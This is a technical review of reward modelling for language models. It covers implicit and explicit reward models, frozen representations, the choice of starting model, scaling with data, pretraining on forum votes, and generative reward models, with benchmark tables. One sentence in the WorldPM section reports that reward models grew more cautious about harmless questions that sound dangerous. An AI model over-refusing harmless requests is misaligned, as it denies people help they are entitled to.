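Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, so the results test whether the analysis still holds when representations aren't frozen. The first experiment used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen responses agreed in one of four wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". The researchers then tested the reward models on new wordings, including "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

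Across four starting models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly, even on new prompts. On the fresh wordings, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models fell to about 0.02, far worse than guessing. The negative coefficients cause this drop. Making "yes" more likely after "the answer is" makes "absolutely" less likely in a similar position, and making "no" less likely leaves more probability for "nope".

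The researchers also computed the max-margin direction from the starting models' representations, before training any reward model. This direction ranked all the new wordings correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the models trained only to predict text. The starting models therefore already represented the difference between agreeing and disagreeing in a form that a linear head could use. However, agreement is a much simpler property than the quality of a response, and the eight training wordings expressed it very clearly.

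For a more realistic test, the researchers used 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat responses that GPT-4 had rated. They trained both kinds of reward model from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using three random seeds for each. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. Each test set had about 200 pairs.

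| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were ahead on all four chat tests. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, while translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by about 3. The explicit models thus kept part of the lead they had on the original wording, but they did not lose less than the implicit models when the wording changed. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set also counts as a change of wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use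 different tokens. This is reasonable, but the drop under translation shows that the explicit models also depend on surface form to some extent.

The researchers ran the same tests on generative reward models, which read a response followed by a question asking whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. These models scored 71.4% on the original wording and averaged 66.6% on the reworded and translated responses, close to the explicit models' results. Like the explicit models, they compute the reward from a representation of the whole response.

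### No clear advantage when the subject changes

On maths and code, by contrast, the implicit models trained on chat scored higher than the explicit models trained on chat, averaging 72.0% against 62.1% across the last three rows of the table. On RewardBench's maths questions, the explicit models did little better than guessing.

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect maths solutions. The explicit models scored 98.8% on RewardBench's maths questions, and the implicit models 51.5%. Both kinds averaged close to 50% across chat and code, but the implicit models were much better on code, at 74.0% against 60.4%, and the explicit models were slightly better on some of the chat sets.

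The update formula is compatible with these failures. A direction that separates better chat responses from worse ones may be almost at right angles to the direction that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training the head on chat comparisons would then barely improve its scoring of maths solutions. The starting model may represent both distinctions, but which one the head uses depends on the comparisons. This doesn't explain why the implicit models did better on code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

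### Does an implicit model have to learn to write good answers?

Earlier researchers had suggested another reason for the weakness of implicit reward models. Such a model gives a response a higher score by making it more probable, so it seems to need to learn to write correct responses as well as recognise them, and for many problems writing them is much harder.

Razin and colleagues proved that this argument fails. An implicit model can score every correct response δ points above every incorrect one even if the total probability of a correct response rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). To show this, they multiplied the starting probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), left the other probabilities unchanged, and divided them all by the new total. If δ equals β, the factor is 2.72, so a model that started out producing a correct response once in a billion attempts could rank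 every correct response above every incorrect one while producing a correct response less than three times in a billion.

The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. Starting from Pythia-1B, they trained both kinds of reward model on 1,000 networks with 10 points each, where the chosen response was a valid route and the rejected one was not. On 200 new networks, the implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%. When they sampled a route from the implicit models for each network in the training and test sets, none was valid.

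In two smaller checks, Razin and colleagues ruled out other differences between the scores as the cause of the gap between the two kinds of model. The gap remained when they trained an explicit model on the average representation of all the tokens in a response, instead of the last token's, and when they trained an implicit model without the reference probabilities.

### Reward heads on frozen models

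If the starting model's representation already separates good responses from bad ones, a reward head should work well with every other weight frozen. Razin and colleagues justify assuming frozen representations by citing ArmoRM, a reward model that performed competitively with this design. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* that ArmoRM's frozen network came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, so it had already learned from comparisons.

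The same is true of the system Wang and colleagues built. They trained Qwen3 models on 95,017 comparisons, then froze them and fitted five linear heads for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, using scores from two other language models. In the 8-billion-weight version, the average of the five heads ranked responses correctly 68.1% of the time across four benchmarks. This shows that linear heads can extract several aspects of quality from one representation, but not how much of that representation existed before the models were trained on the comparisons.

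Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They froze Gemma-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model, trained only a small nonlinear head on it, and compared the result with a reward model whose weights were all trained. They tested both on familiar data, from the same collection as the training data, and on HHH-Alignment, a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

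| Training comparisons | Familiar data: frozen | Familiar data: fully trained | HHH-Alignment: frozen | HHH-Alignment: fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 73.4% |

The frozen model's accuracy on familiar data stayed at about 64% with ten times as many comparisons, so the limit was the representation or the small head, not the amount of data. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretrained features alone are not enough for learning preferences. But they argue that training the whole model can distort useful features, because the reward head starts from random weights, and that the distortion makes the model less accurate on unfamiliar data.

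This distortion can arise because the explicit score is u · h. Training moves the representation of a chosen response in the direction of u and that of a rejected response in the opposite direction. Since u is random at the start, the first updates push the inherited representation in directions unrelated to quality.

To limit the damage, Yang and colleagues kept the model's original output layer and trained it to produce the chosen responses while the reward head learned to score them. With 40,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on familiar data and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, which was unfamiliar. The much larger gain on unfamiliar data suggests that the starting model's features help a reward model generalise if training doesn't overwrite them. But the extra loss also trains the model further on the chosen responses, which may explain part of the gain.

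Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found a similarly modest signal in another model. Kirin used pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people had chosen the reply they preferred. A linear head trained on 32,000 of these pairs, using a frozen 2.6-billion-weight model, picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%, while always choosing the longer reply was right only 51.8% of the time. An earlier version had reported 95.2% for a different network. Kirin withdrew this figure after finding that the network usually picked whichever reply came first, and that the test had always put the reply people preferred first.

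A frozen representation seems to be most useful when labels are few or unreliable. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with fewer than 600,000 weights on frozen representations from Gemma-2B, using between 500 and 10,000 comparisons. When comparisons were scarce or nearly half the labels were wrong, the small models did as well as or better than reward models made by training Gemma-2B itself. With more and cleaner data, they kept up on harmlessness but fell behind on helpfulness. They also consistently beat reward models made by training GPT-2, so a good frozen representation helped more than being able to adapt a weaker one. The labels came from an existing reward model, whose preferences may be easier to recover than people's.

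Correctness in reasoning may be easier to read from a language model's hidden representations than human preference is. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a linear model that gives each token a score and a weight, using the hidden representations a language model produces while solving a problem. The linear model selected answers better than conventional reward models with more than 20,000 times as many parameters.

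*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that linear heads on frozen image-and-text models can have similar benchmark scores while specialising in different things, depending on the layer they read and the comparisons they learn from. Higher accuracy on pairs did not always lead to better choices in best-of-n sampling, so accuracy on pairs is not a sufficient test of such a head.

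### How much data a good representation needs

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues assume a suitable representation and ask how quickly a policy improves with more data. Each response has a fixed list of features φ(x, y), which plays the same role as a frozen hidden representation. The true reward is a linear function of these features, θ* · φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ*. The policy has the form of the KL-penalised solution, reference(y) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Z, and training sets θ to maximise reward minus the KL penalty on n prompts.

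With n training prompts, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one on prompts in general by at most a constant times n^(−1/2), with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many training prompts therefore roughly halve the bound. The rate does not get worse as the number of features grows, which matters for representations with thousands of features.

This depends on a condition called feature coverage. The responses to the training prompts differ along certain directions in feature space. Li and colleagues assume that the features of every possible response to every possible prompt lie almost entirely within those directions, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In the example with a length number, if all the training responses were equally long, the length direction would be uncovered, and a much longer response would break the assumption.

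Here n is the number of prompts, not comparisons. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of any response is available during training, so their result does not cover the errors of a reward model that learns from human choices. Earlier analyses estimated the reward from comparisons, but Li and colleagues point out that these analyses require thorough data coverage, which is rare when there are many features.

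Other parts of the analysis are also far from practice. With stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one randomly chosen prompt per step, the proof requires about n⁴ steps to reach the n^(−1/2) rate. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10¹⁶ steps. The analysis also assumes that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, so a representation with 4,096 numbers would allow at most 4,096 possible responses per prompt. Li and colleagues checked the rate only in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

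Most importantly, the bound assumes a fixed representation in which the true reward is exactly linear. It does not explain why a network trained to predict text would learn such a representation. The frozen Gemma model's plateau at about 64% suggests that a real starting model may only partly satisfy the assumption.

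## Forty starting models trained on one preference set

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained forty language models on the same preference data to find out how much the choice of starting model matters. All were chat models, already tuned to follow instructions. They came from ten publishers and had between 0.5 and 10.3 billion weights. The researchers suspected that many developers chose a starting model out of habit, because about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on a Llama 3 model.

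The researchers trained each model in two ways. The first was ordinary Bradley–Terry training on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons. The second used HelpSteer2, in which annotators had rated the same responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The reward head had one output per quality and learned to reproduce the ratings. The researchers combined these outputs into one score, using the weights that best matched a held-out set of comparisons. They tried ten learning rates for every model, because a rate that suits one model can ruin another.

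They tested the resulting reward models on the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four. *RewardBench* (2024) describes its queries as challenging and out-of-distribution, so a good score requires some generalisation beyond the training data.

### Gains over the usual choice

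Ahrabian and colleagues sorted the models into three size groups and compared the best model in each with that group's Llama model. They report gains of 3% to 14%, which match the percentage-point differences in their full results (3.1 to 14.3). The table shows both models for each group.

| Starting model (chat version) | Billions of weights | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
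| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.61 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.21 | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.09 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.03 | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.62 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.24 | 88.1 | 72.3 |

The 14-point gain comes partly from size, because Gemma-2-2B has twice as many weights as the Llama model it beat. But Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B both beat their slightly larger Llama counterparts with either kind of training. Scores also rose with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen family. Among models of about 7 billion weights trained on ratings, Qwen1.5 scored 75.2, Qwen2 scored 81.0 and Qwen2.5 scored 86.5. Alibaba increased the pretraining text from 4 to 7 to 18 trillion tokens over these generations, but it also changed other parts of the training, so we can't credit the improvement to the extra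 text alone.

The ranking of starting models depends heavily on whether they are trained on ratings or comparisons. Falcon3-10B came third of the forty with ratings and joint 33rd with comparisons, while Phi-3-small went from 30th to second. Ahrabian and colleagues found that training on comparisons was unstable and often overfitted, and some of the resulting models barely beat guessing. A low score in the last column may therefore mean that training went badly rather than that the starting model lacked a useful representation.

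The comparisons can support much higher scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 93.7 on RewardBench for a reward model built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and 93.3 when its developers repeated the training. They trained the model on ratings before comparisons, so the larger starting model and the training on ratings may both have helped.

### Which abilities predict a good reward model

Trying forty models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to choose a starting model that needed less computing. They compared the reward models' scores with the starting models' results on more than thirty ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety. Many of the correlations were 0.8 or higher, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples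 written to make language models answer incorrectly.

We would expect this if a reward model draws on its starting model's abilities. However, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and five combinations of the benchmarks captured about 97% of the variation among the forty models. ANLI may predict well simply because it measures general ability well.

A high correlation across forty models of very different quality doesn't help much in picking the best one. The researchers shortlisted benchmarks whose top five included at least two of the five best starting models and whose top ten included at least seven of the ten best. They also fitted a regression using five predictors, which were two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of weights. It identified 18% more of the best models than the best single benchmark did, averaged over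 cutoffs from the top five to the top ten. But they fitted the final regression to all forty models and measured its success on the same forty, so it may do less well on new ones.

The researchers also estimated how familiar each model was with a million documents from sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia, using the average log-probability it gave to their opening tokens. Adding these estimates to the regression cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. A model can give a document a high probability without having been trained on it, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of particular pretraining data.

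### Checkpoints from one lineage

Model families differ in many ways at once. Tulu 3, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, allows a narrower comparison because the institute released a checkpoint after each training stage. The stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. Ahrabian and colleagues trained a reward model from each checkpoint on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

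| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| After DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Starting from the SFT model instead of the pretrained one raised the overall score by 11.3 points (a relative gain of 15.5%). More than four-fifths of the gain came from hard chat and safety. Hard chat includes pairs in which the worse response looks appealing, and the reward model built from the pretrained checkpoint was barely better than guessing on them. Easy chat gained only 1.4 points because it had little room to improve.

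Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the gain to the many examples of safe behaviour and difficult conversations in post-training data. This is plausible because learning when to refuse requires a model to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, and a reward head can use the same distinction. Two other chat models built on the same pretrained Llama scored 83.2 and 81.1, so the benefit isn't specific to Tulu's training.

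The decline after the SFT stage is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the later stages focus on human preferences and somewhat weaken other abilities. But the largest losses were in reasoning, which they found surprising because the reinforcement learning stage was meant to improve mathematics. They note that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs concern code, and leave the question to future work.

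Only three checkpoints from a single training recipe support this decline. When the researchers trained the same three on comparisons instead of ratings, the overall scores were 62.1, 58.6 and 58.8, so the SFT model was again the best starting point. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the score on easy chat rose from 65.4 to 78.5, while the score on hard chat fell from 53.9 to 38.6, well below chance. The researchers did not train the pretrained model on comparisons, so the 11-point benefit of supervised fine-tuning was shown only for ratings.

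### The same checkpoints with more comparisons

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, all with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained on two sets of comparisons, separately and together. The Tulu set has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork set has 80,000 selected from public datasets. The table gives the best result for each starting model with both sets combined.

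| Starting model | Maths | Safety | Ties | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
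| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Instruction tuning helped here too, but scores did not decline after the SFT stage. The three Tulu checkpoints had almost the same average score, though the later ones were better on maths and worse on safety. Malik and colleagues note that these differences match the strengths of the checkpoints themselves, which suggests that skills from post-training carry over to the reward model. About half of the Llama and Qwen chat models' advantage over their pretrained versions came from the "ties" domain, where questions have several right answers.

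The two studies may disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also scored some of their models on the original RewardBench. A reward model built on the SFT checkpoint got 85.9, while two built on the final Tulu checkpoint got 83.7 and 81.6. This drop is in the same direction as the one Ahrabian and colleagues found. On RewardBench 2, the model that had scored 83.7 was slightly ahead of the SFT-based model. However, the SFT-based model was trained at three times the learning rate of the others, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint.

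In mathematics, the choice of model family mattered more than the training stage. The reward model built on the 7-billion-weight Qwen chat model scored 71.6, ahead of those built on 70-billion-weight Llama and Tulu models. The pretrained Qwen model already led the pretrained Llama by 7 points, so much of the advantage was there before instruction tuning. Other skills depended mainly on the comparisons. For every starting model of this size, training on the Tulu set alone gave factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher than training on the Skywork set alone. The Skywork set gave scores 7 to 22 points higher for recognising on-topic answers. Combining the sets gave the best average for every starting model tested with all three options.

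The amount of training can also affect how much of an inherited skill the reward model keeps. Ouyang and colleagues found that a second pass over the data made InstructGPT's reward model worse, but eight of the 18 best models in this study were trained for two passes. A third pass seldom helped. With the Tulu comparisons, the Qwen-based reward model's maths score fell from 70.5 after one pass to 64.5 after two and 61.2 after three, although its average barely changed. Further training may have overwritten some of what made Qwen a good starting model, as Yang and colleagues' account of distorted features would predict, but these scores come from single runs.

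Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour their own starting model's writing. They had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Qwen, for example, ranked Qwen's responses a little higher than other reward models did, whichever set of comparisons they had trained on. Reward models also inherit other leanings from their starting models, including the differences in values that *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes.

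### Changing the amount of data as well

HelpSteer2 is small, and Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change the results. If more comparisons can make up for a weaker starting model, the differences between starting models should shrink as the dataset grows. Testing this requires varying both the starting model and the number of comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models from three pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-weight reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They then used each trained model for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, had the large model judge the quality of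 the results, and recorded the highest average quality at any n.

For all three sizes, this peak closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. With natural logarithms, √(log M) rises by 0.42 between 600 and 6,000 comparisons and by 0.34 between 30,000 and 300,000, so each tenfold increase in data brings a slightly smaller gain than the last. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no added noise. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

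Aouad and colleagues derived this curve from a simple model of selection. If the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. More comparisons make it possible to identify the best of a larger set. But because the draws are independent, a comparison in this selection model gives no information about responses outside the dataset. In the experiment, the reward models ranked new responses to new prompts, which they could do only by generalising. The curve may describe the growth well, but its derivation leaves out this generalisation, which the starting model would have to explain. The three models also came from one family and one stage of training, so the experiment can't show whether a better family needs fewer comparisons.

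Two smaller studies are consistent with these results. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen chat models from four families. The number of comparisons had a broadly similar effect for all four, but results varied more when data were scarce. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trained all the weights of three models on two preference datasets. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 60.5% with Pythia-70M to 66.8% with Llama-3.2-1B and 68.4% with Llama-3.2-3B. On the other, it rose from 60.8% to 64.4% and 66.5%.

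A much larger dataset seems to narrow the gaps between starting models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on the same 26 million comparisons, most of them labelled or filtered automatically. The models built on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 89.9 and 93.0 on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues got 67.8 and 77.7 from the same starting models, even with their more successful method. The gap between the two sizes fell from 10 points to 3, though scores near 100 leave less room for differences.

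High scores on the original RewardBench are also a poor guide to performance on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that models scoring over 90 on it did not reliably do better on seven newer benchmarks than models scoring about 80. On RewardBench 2, their leading reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 5.7 points higher than the one built on Qwen3-8B, although Qwen had beaten Llama at this size in the forty-model study. The two studies used different Qwen generations, data and benchmarks, so their results are compatible, but they show that the ranking of model families is not fixed. Even a reliable ranking would not be enough to choose a reward model for training a policy, because it also matters whether the two share a lineage.

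### The missing control with random weights

Every starting model in these experiments had been pretrained, as in OpenAI's early work, so the results don't show how much pretraining contributes in total. No published test of language reward models seems to include a network of the same architecture trained from random weights on the same comparisons, which would be the control needed to measure this. Some papers use wording that suggests they include one. The reward model that *Libra* (2025) describes as trained "from scratch" started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. The "non-pre-trained" reward model in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also started from an existing language model, and skipped only an extra training stage that the developers had added.

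The nearest equivalent is an experiment with the video game *Bleeding Edge*. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 103 million weights to imitate human players, then used its hidden representations to train a reward model. The task was to reach a particular exit from the starting area. A program generated the comparisons, preferring attempts that reached the exit and, among those, faster ones. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly. Using random projections of the game's images instead of the imitation network's representations lowered accuracy at every dataset size and made it vary more between runs.

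This supports the idea that a representation learned for another purpose reduces the number of comparisons needed. But a random projection is much simpler than a full network with random weights, which could have learned a representation from the comparisons. Reaching an exit is also a far clearer goal than writing a good response, so the benefit may be much larger or smaller for language.

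## Adding a training stage before the human comparisons

Developers with only a small set of human comparisons can first train a checkpoint on another task that involves judgement but whose data costs less to collect. This extra stage can be far larger than any set of human comparisons, because forum users have voted on millions of answers and language models can write responses in almost any quantity. The risk is that the model learns to favour something annotators don't want and then has to unlearn it.

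### Votes, accepted answers and reverted edits

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a training stage between ordinary pretraining and the human comparisons. They called it preference model pretraining, using "preference model" as another name for a reward model. They collected 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more upvotes counted as better, with a bonus if the asker had accepted it. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit comments, and the last 1.4 million came from Wikipedia sections that an editor had restored after suspected vandalism, with the restored version counting as better.

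The researchers trained models with 13 million to 52 billion weights on these pairs for one pass, then on small samples from seven datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of an event) and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 comparisons, the added stage clearly raised the accuracy of models with more than about a billion weights, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less.

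Before training on any annotator's labels, these models had learned which answers forum users upvote and what vandalism looks like. Applying that to summaries and moral questions is a large change of subject. However, the final tests used held-out examples from the same dataset as the last round of training, so they measured how quickly a model with this earlier training learns a new task, not how well it performs after a further distribution shift.

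In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried a smaller version, training the model on fewer than 200,000 general comparisons and then on preferences specific to a field such as business or literature. They wanted to stop the specialised training from erasing the general judgement learned earlier. Using more varied general comparisons helped, as did having the model imitate the preferred responses during the specialised training. ChatGPT wrote the field-specific responses while playing an expert, so the results are weak evidence about real specialists.

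### Why good-or-bad labels transferred better than rankings

If answer A had beaten answer B in the votes, Askell and colleagues replaced that ranking with two comparisons. The model had to score A labelled GOOD above A labelled BAD, and B labelled BAD above B labelled GOOD. Both texts in each comparison contained the same answer, so the model had to judge which label suited it.

After training on 500 comparisons from the final task, models prepared with these binary labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models prepared with the original rankings. The advantage shrank to 2 points after 5,000 comparisons. The result surprised some of the researchers, because a reward model's scores also form a ranking.

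Askell and colleagues' explanation is that training on rankings fixes an order among texts, and a new task may need a different order. To test this, they ranked 676 two-letter symbols at random and made four scrambled copies of the ranking, with 10, 40, 160 and 640 random swaps. They trained models on a scrambled copy first and then on the original. Models trained first on a more scrambled copy needed more comparisons in the second stage, and beyond some point they did worse than models with no first stage. Training first on labels that only marked each symbol as top or bottom half worked about as well as training first on a moderately scrambled ranking. Askell and colleagues therefore see binary labels as a compromise. A first ranking close to the final one would work better, but developers seldom have one.

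### Fifteen million comparisons from Stack Exchange

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, measured how well a reward model performs after training on forum votes, before it sees any purpose-made comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They then tested the models directly on benchmarks of chat responses, which is a stronger test of distribution shift than the one in 2021.

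The choice of forum mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84.4 on RewardBench with pairs from Stack Exchange, 77.0 with pairs from Reddit and 69.0 with pairs from Quora. Pairs from the mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so the model learns much from the votes that doesn't depend on the subject.

More training improved some kinds of judgement but not others. On adversarial tests, where the worse response is well written but wrong or off-topic, the loss fell steadily for all three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights). On objective tests, where the answer can be checked, the smallest model didn't improve on any test, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved throughout. On subjective tests, which use the preferences of people or GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling or rose.

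The researchers suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure then rose slowly while the first stayed about the same. The model had quickly learned to use length as a shortcut and spent much of its training correcting this, so it scored worse on tests whose judges favour long answers. But scores adjusted for length and formatting did not improve with more training either, so style can't be the whole explanation. The models also became more cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous.

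### How a generative reward model reuses the output layer

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer, which other reward models replace with a reward head. It takes an instruction, a prompt and two responses, and outputs the token "A" if the first response is better or "B" if the second is. Some versions generate written reasoning before the label.

The output layer computes a logit for each token by multiplying the hidden representation h by that token's own list of weights. If w_A and w_B are the weights for the two labels, and we ignore all other tokens, then

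P(A) = σ((w_A − w_B) · h).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with w_A − w_B in place of the reward head. w_A − w_B comes from the starting model, whereas a new reward head starts as random numbers. A chat model can already answer "which response is better?" to some extent, so training starts from an existing ability to judge responses. The representation also covers both responses at once, so the model can compare them in detail instead of scoring each alone.

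With this design, the model's judgement can depend on which response comes first, and the model needs something to compare each response with. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) handles both problems by pairing each new response with a reference response, running the model in both orders, and averaging the two probabilities that the new response is better.

They also compared the two designs on the same data. Each reward model in the table started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from 400,000 comparisons in a public collection called Unified-Feedback.

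| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Reward head, also imitating chosen responses | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain generative model was less accurate than the plain reward head on familiar data and more accurate on both unfamiliar sets. Reusing the output layer could explain this. So could the researchers' suggestion that long inputs with two responses and an instruction make training noisier and overfitting harder. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Razin and colleagues found no such advantage on reworded chat responses.

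### Learning from responses that nobody has judged

The last row of the table adds a stage without labels. GRAM first learns to write two responses to a prompt, one after the other, by making this loss small:

loss = −log P(first response | prompt) − log P(second response | prompt, first response).

The model learns what responses to a prompt look like from the first term, and how one response relates to another from the second. It learns which response is better only afterwards, from labelled comparisons, with a target probability of 90% for the correct label instead of 100%. This adjustment, called label smoothing, adds 0.1 × (logit of the correct label − logit of the other) to the Bradley–Terry loss. The total is smallest when the correct label's logit is higher by log 9, or about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the model towards ever greater confidence.

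GRAM was also more robust to optimisation. Wang, Gan and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-n sampling and scored the results with a separately trained reward model. With the other reward models, quality began to fall once the KL divergence passed 3, which corresponds to choosing from about 54 responses. GRAM reduced this decline in tests with up to 244 responses.

After training on 3,000 summary comparisons, GRAM ranked 75.6% of test pairs correctly, against 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000. But GRAM had already learned from its 400,000 general comparisons, so the unlabelled stage alone did not make up for the 89,000 fewer summary labels. A smaller experiment omitted the general comparisons and trained a model on 100,000 unlabelled pairs, then on 5,000 labelled summary comparisons.

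| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, with summaries included | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

About 11 of the 18 points gained came from pairs unrelated to summarising. The other 7 or so depended on training on the right kind of text beforehand, so the stage works partly by reducing the distribution shift.

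*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* describes a different task, called POLAR, in which a model learns to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. The idea comes from the formula behind implicit reward models, in which the reward depends on how the best policy differs from the starting one. A model that can tell how close a response is to a target policy's writing could therefore supply a reward.

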